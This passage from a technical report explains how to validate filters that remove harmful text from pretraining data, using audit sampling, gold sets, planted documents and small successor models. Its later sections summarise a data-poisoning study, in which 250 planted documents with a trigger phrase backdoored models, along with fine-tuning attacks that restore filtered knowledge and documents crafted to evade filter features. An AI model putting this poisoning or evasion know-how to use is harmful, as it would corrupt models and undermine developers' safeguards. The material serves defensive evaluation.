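Whether errors shrink depends on the kind of label. In Rathi and Radford's weak-to-strong test, the stronger classifier improved on its teacher only when trained on token labels, so repeating the process with document labels could make the labels worse each round. The test covered only one round, and Rathi and Radford leave open how capable a labeler must be to label data reliably for a model of a given size.

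A developer can check whether labeling gets worse over generations by testing each generation's labeler on the same outside examples. If the error rises, the developer can go back to the earlier labeler, as long as its weights and SAE are still available.

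## What validation is needed before high-stakes use?

Before high-stakes use, the developer needs a good F1 score and also needs to know how much harmful text the filter left in the corpus and what the successor can do after training on that corpus.

The amount of checking needed depends on the use. Someone exploring a dataset can read the passages that activate a feature, and a wrong label wastes only a little time. A developer replacing an existing filter should compare both filters on the same gold labels and train a small model on the output of each. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, for example to justify publishing its weights, needs the most checking. It depends on every kind of harmful text the filter might have missed, and on what users can add later through fine-tuning or in a prompt.

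### How many documents does someone have to read?

Suppose 1,000 of every million documents are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of them while flagging 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 900 | 9,990 |
| Kept | 100 | 989,010 |

Only 8% of the removed documents are harmful, but the developer may accept this because the filter removes just over 1% of the corpus. The bigger problem is the 100 harmful documents that remain, about 1 in 10,000 of those kept.

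Now suppose the developer wants to show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 kept documents are harmful. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, a random sample of $n$ kept documents would contain no harmful ones with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^n \approx e^{-n/100{,}000}$$

This falls to 5% when $n$ is about 300,000. A developer who reads that many documents and finds none harmful can therefore make the claim with 95% confidence. At one minute per document, the reading takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

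A filter has to be much better than the target to pass this test reliably. If 1 in 200,000 kept documents is harmful, which is half the limit, the sample will still contain at least one harmful document 78% of the time. An audit that tolerates one harmful document needs a sample of about 474,000. If reviewers overlook one harmful document in five, an audit that tolerates none needs 375,000 documents instead of 300,000. A bad filter can be detected sooner, since the first 30,000 documents kept by the filter in the table would contain about three harmful ones.

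The developer could instead test the filter on documents already known to be harmful. If it catches all 300 in a random sample, its recall is at least 99% with 95% confidence. If the corpus has 1,000 harmful documents per million, the filter would then miss at most 10 per million, or 1 in 100,000. This takes a thousandth of the reading needed to check a random sample of kept documents, but unlike that method, it works only if the 300 documents are representative of the harmful text in the corpus and the developer knows how common such text is.

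### Sampling by score

A developer can reduce the reading by concentrating on documents that the filter nearly removed. Suppose 90% of the remaining harmful documents are among the 1% of kept documents with the highest scores. If 1 in 100,000 kept documents is harmful overall, the rate in this top 1% is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.00001}{0.01} = 0.0009$$

or about 1 in 1,100. The developer then needs to read only about 3,300 documents from the top 1% instead of 300,000 from the whole corpus.

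The sample can be this small only if 90% of the remaining harmful documents score in the top 1%, as assumed. If the features miss a whole subject, harmful documents about it will have low scores. If only 10% of the remaining harmful documents were in the top 1%, they would make up 1 in 10,000 of the documents there, and a sample of 3,300 would contain no harmful documents 72% of the time.

The developer should therefore also read some low-scoring documents. If 30,000 of them contain nothing harmful, the harmful share among low-scoring documents is probably below 1 in 10,000. That is a weaker guarantee, but reading these documents could reveal a large gap. The developer could also choose documents by their scores from a different kind of detector, such as a prompted model.

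To estimate the total number of harmful documents from an uneven sample, the developer divides each find by its chance of selection:

$$\hat{H} = \sum_{i\ \text{harmful}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability that document $i$ entered the sample. Each harmful document found counts as 10 if reviewers read one in ten documents from its group, and as 1,000 if they read one in a thousand. Finding a single harmful document among those with low scores can therefore change the estimate a lot.

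### Estimating what two detectors both missed

A second detector can help estimate how many harmful documents remain undiscovered. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many in the next catch are already marked.

Suppose detector A finds 800 harmful documents, detector B finds 600, and 560 documents are on both lists. B has found 70% of the documents on A's list. If the two detectors work independently, B should also have found about 70% of all the harmful documents, so the total is about

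$$\frac{800 \times 600}{560} \approx 857$$

Together the detectors found 840 documents, so they missed about 17.

The estimate is too low when the detectors tend to find the same documents, which may happen when SAE features and keyword lists respond to the same vocabulary. Suppose the corpus also contains 300 documents about a drug that both detectors miss. The counts of 800, 600 and 560 don't change, so the estimate is still 857, although the true total is about 1,157.

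Detectors that specialize in different subjects cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If A mostly finds phone scams and B mostly finds investment scams, few documents will be on both lists. False alarms also raise the estimate. Adding 200 harmless documents to A's list would raise it to 1,071, so reviewers need to confirm the finds before the estimate is calculated.

The main worry with features from one model is that they may all miss the same documents. An estimate of several hundred missed documents is still a good reason to reject a filter, but an estimate of 17 is weak evidence that the filter is ready.

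### What belongs in a gold set?

Gold labels should come from outside the model family, or they may repeat its mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers for text about weapons on documents written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same model scored highest as a classifier on those documents, but that success didn't carry over to real data. The harmful test documents were answers to questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge that the researchers also used to evaluate the successors, so the classifier test and the successor evaluation weren't fully independent.

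Chen and colleagues read samples of real documents that the filter had flagged and found the kind of information they wanted to remove. This is a useful check on precision, but not on recall.

A random sample of the corpus will contain few harmful documents, so the developer also needs harmful documents that experts have found by other means. The gold set should include harmless documents on the same subjects, such as chemistry textbooks and banks' warnings about fraud, because without them a feature that only detects the topic could appear to detect danger.

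The developer should measure recall separately for each subject, which takes many examples. If the gold set has 30 documents about toxicology and the filter catches all of them, its true recall on that subject could still be as low as about 90%.

When harmful documents are rare, even a low rate of labeling errors can ruin a gold set. Suppose 100 of 100,000 random documents are harmful, and reviewers wrongly label 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. The gold set then has 999 false harmful labels and 100 true ones. A filter that catches 90% of harmful documents and flags 1% of harmless ones would catch about 100 of these 1,099 documents, so its recall would appear to be 9% instead of 90%. Reviewers can also make errors more often than this. In the user study by Boecking and colleagues, people misjudged about 9% of film reviews and 2% of product reviews. A second expert should therefore reread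 every document that the first one labeled harmful.

### Does weak supervision work without clean labels?

In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that weak supervision fails without correctly labeled examples, even when the model isn't trained on them directly. Researchers in this field usually keep such examples as a validation set, which they use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Zhu and colleagues tested how much five popular methods depend on this set, using eight datasets for tasks such as sorting news by topic and finding names in text.

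With clean validation labels, all the methods produced models more accurate than the weak labels they had trained on. With weak validation labels, the models were barely more accurate than their training labels and did no better than models with randomly chosen settings. A developer who uses feature votes both to train a classifier and to tune it could run into the same problem.

For the weak supervision methods, the benefit of clean labels leveled off at about 30 examples per class on most classification tasks. But Zhu and colleagues got more out of the clean examples by training on them. With 10 per class, fine-tuning on them alone beat one of the best weak supervision methods on three of four text-classification tasks. Weak supervision was better with fewer than five per class.

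Training first on weak labels and then on clean ones also worked well. This simple baseline nearly matched the more complicated methods, even with only five clean examples per class. Training on examples that contradicted the weak labels helped a model unlearn some of the biases it had picked up from them. For feature-based labels, such examples might include harmless chemistry texts that many features flag.

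In their reply, Zhang and colleagues reproduced the results on the older benchmarks but argued that those tasks were too easy, with few classes and little need for expertise. On their harder tasks, it took far more hand labels to match weak supervision. Better labeling functions also helped, such as when they improved the functions for finding relations between chemicals and proteins by considering how far apart the two names were in the text.

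Even so, their method used clean labels. They read 24 labeled examples before writing functions for unfair contract clauses and 250 before writing functions for product reviews, and they used a clean validation set to decide when to stop training. The two papers disagree about how many hand labels weak supervision can replace, but neither supports eliminating hand labels entirely.

If 1 in 1,000 documents is harmful, collecting ten examples per class by random sampling means reading about 10,000 documents to find the ten harmful ones.

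Developers can also use clean labels to repair labeling functions. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that labels a product review positive if it contains the word "star". The rule is wrong about one-star reviews, so the system adds a condition that makes it vote "negative" when "one" also appears. The system looks for the fewest changes to the functions' votes that make them accurate enough on the labeled examples, and a few dozen examples were enough to improve the labels considerably. Similarly, a developer could stop a fraud feature from voting on pages that warn customers about scams. A repair isn't guaranteed to improve labels on the rest of the data, so the developer has to test it on gold labels that weren't used to make it.

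### Can experts check features instead of documents?

Checking a labeling function can be much faster than labeling documents, because one judgment affects every document the function votes on. Boecking and colleagues built a system, Interactive Weak Supervision, in which experts judge whether candidate functions are useful, one at a time. The system uses their answers to choose which functions to show next. One version uses only functions that a person has approved, and Boecking and colleagues recommend it where security or legal concerns require such approval.

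Nine people with a computer science background took part in a test of this version. Each function checked for a single word, such as one that might indicate a positive review. Participants saw the word and the label it stood for, and could open four short excerpts containing it.

| Task | Average time per function | Average time per review | Reviews needed to match 200 function judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
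| Product reviews | 8.3 seconds | 10.3 seconds | about 600 |
| Film reviews | 6.0 seconds | 24.3 seconds | more than 1,000 |

The last column comes from a simulation that selected the most informative reviews and labeled them without errors. For film reviews, judging 200 functions takes 20 minutes at these speeds, while labeling 1,000 reviews takes almost seven hours.

SAE features would take longer to check than single words, because an expert would have to read passages where each feature fires instead of relying on its description. Reading these passages can reveal features that fire on harmless text, but it can't reveal harmful subjects for which the SAE has no feature.

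The system's method for choosing a limited number of functions is also a poor fit for rare harm. It ranks the sufficiently accurate functions by

$$(2\alpha_j - 1)\, l_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the accuracy of function $j$ when it votes and $l_j$ is the share of examples on which it votes. A feature for a rare toxin that is 95% accurate but fires on 1 in 10,000 documents scores 0.00009. One that is 75% accurate and fires on 1% of documents scores 0.005, over 50 times as much. A developer who wants to catch rare harm should keep the toxin feature anyway.

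### Planting documents and changing their form

A developer can test the whole pipeline by planting known harmful documents in the corpus, running the filter, and counting how many it removes. This catches mistakes that a test of the classifier alone would miss, such as software reading only the first page of each document. The planted documents need identifiers so that, before training starts, the developer can delete any that the filter missed.

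Pipelines with several stages especially need this test. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* first checked each document against a list of biology terms, which Llama 3.3 70B had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers. Only documents with at least two of the terms went on to a trained classifier. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed at the first stage, so the classifier never saw them. If the list misses 20% of harmful documents and the classifier catches 95% of the rest, the overall recall is

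$$0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.76$$

Testing the classifier alone would give 95%. The researchers knew filters make such errors and chose strict settings to reduce them. Their strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with enough listed terms.

The developer should plant the same material in different forms, including in another language, as a table or a transcript, and as one paragraph in a long harmless manual. A feature that works in English may not activate on a translation, as happened with the "living room" feature in French. The paragraph in the manual tests whether pooling activations across a document weakens the signal.

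Commercial corpora contain all these forms. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of multilingual text, along with captions and transcripts from images, audio and video. A filter tested only on English web pages could perform quite differently on the rest of such a corpus.

Planting harmful documents measures the filter's recall only for the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant. Several experts choosing documents independently, without seeing the list of features, are more likely to include something the filter misses.

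### Training small successors

The most direct test of a filter is to train models on its output. A developer should train at least three small models: one on unfiltered data, one on filtered data, and one on data with the same number of tokens removed at random. The third model shows how much performance falls from the loss of data alone.

Suppose the models answer 45%, 35% and 43% of hazardous questions correctly, in that order, and guessing gives 25%. Compared with the unfiltered model, filtering seems to remove 50% of the advantage over guessing. Compared with the randomly filtered model, it removes

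$$\frac{43-35}{43-25} \approx 44\%$$

Chen and colleagues instead dealt with this problem by drawing on a larger pool of documents until the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. The developer should still repeat the training with different seeds. With 1,000 questions per model, a difference of up to about four percentage points could be due to chance.

A model can also score well on a test without having the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. On WMDP's biology questions, *Deep Ignorance* found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, where random guessing would score 25%. *Deep Ignorance* therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. It also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored at chance on that version.

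Small successors may be too weak to show any effect from filtering. When Rathi and Radford trained on ordinary web text, even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on the medical tests, which is partly why they switched to educational pages. A developer can instead measure how well the models predict text on the subject, or test the filter on an easier related subject, such as medicine. Either way, the developer has to assume the result will hold for the full-size successor and the dangerous capability itself.

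If a model's weights will be public, the developer should also try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Even if the developer's attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

### How few missed documents matter?

A few hundred documents designed to change a model's behavior can be enough to do so. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents, designed to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

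For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned documents predicted whether the attack succeeded much better than their share of the data did. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. In a related experiment, further training on clean data weakened the effect of the poisoning.

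The planted documents all taught the same simple response, but harmful documents about pathogens that slip through a filter each contain different facts, and a model has to combine many of them to become useful to an attacker. The figure of 250 therefore isn't a safe limit for missed documents. Teaching a complicated skill may take many more, and nobody has shown that the number stays constant for such skills.

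Still, the result is a reason to count missed documents as well as calculate their share. In a corpus of a billion documents, a harmful share of 1 in 100,000 means 10,000 harmful documents. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 250 remain, a developer would have to read about 12 million random documents and find no harmful ones. If 250 did remain, an audit of 300,000 random documents would have only a 7% chance of including any of them.

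Random audits are a poor defense against deliberate poisoning. An attacker could also write documents that activate none of the features the filter uses. Developers would have to supplement the filter by checking where documents came from, looking for unusual repetition, and testing the finished model.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Even a perfect filter only controls what the model learns in training. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether filtered models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a question about each of 1,000 biology abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

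Circuit breaking, a post-training method that makes harmful text produce scrambled activations, made the models worse at using the abstracts. But none of the models, even those with both safeguards, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

How much this matters depends on who has the information. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. A capable model might still explain the paper, combine it with others or correct the reader's mistakes, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure. A developer who keeps the weights private could make use of this weakness by giving only approved users access to a database of sensitive papers.

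The researchers also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. They cite other studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. Filtering can support the claim that a model has little knowledge of a subject unless someone supplies it, but a developer should say that the model can't help with the subject only after testing it with documents, search tools and fine-tuning.

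### What do developers disclose?

Developers have published far too little for outsiders to judge their filters. *Deep Ignorance* noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked the result.

OpenAI's September 2026 summary for GPT-6 Astra is also brief. It lists automated filtering, keyword rules, model-based classifiers and hash-matching (comparing files with known ones) as measures that may help remove illegal content, but it gives no error rates and describes no outside check on the filters. It also names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic training data, so checks from outside the model family would be especially useful.

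The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence about filtering, which mentions reducing personal information. The card's overview partly attributes the model's improved alignment to the composition of its pretraining data. Outsiders would need comparisons between models trained on different data to test that explanation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "deduplication and classification" among the methods for cleaning and filtering training data. Anthropic also has outside evaluators test versions of the model with and without harmlessness training, and considers their findings when making release decisions. These tests could expose a dangerous ability that filtering failed to prevent, but they don't measure how much harmful text the filter missed.

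An outside auditor could measure how much harmful material the filter misses without access to the whole corpus. The developer would let the auditor plant harmful documents before filtering and choose a random sample of the kept documents afterwards. The auditor could then publish the share of planted documents that the filter caught, the size of the sample and the number of harmful documents in it.

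None of these descriptions of filtering mentions labels from internal features, but they are too general to rule such labels out. A "model-based classifier" could be a prompted model, a small fine-tuned one, or a probe trained on SAE labels. Rathi lists Anthropic as an affiliation on the medical filtering paper, but the paper's experiments used small research models, so they don't show that Anthropic labels Claude's training data this way.
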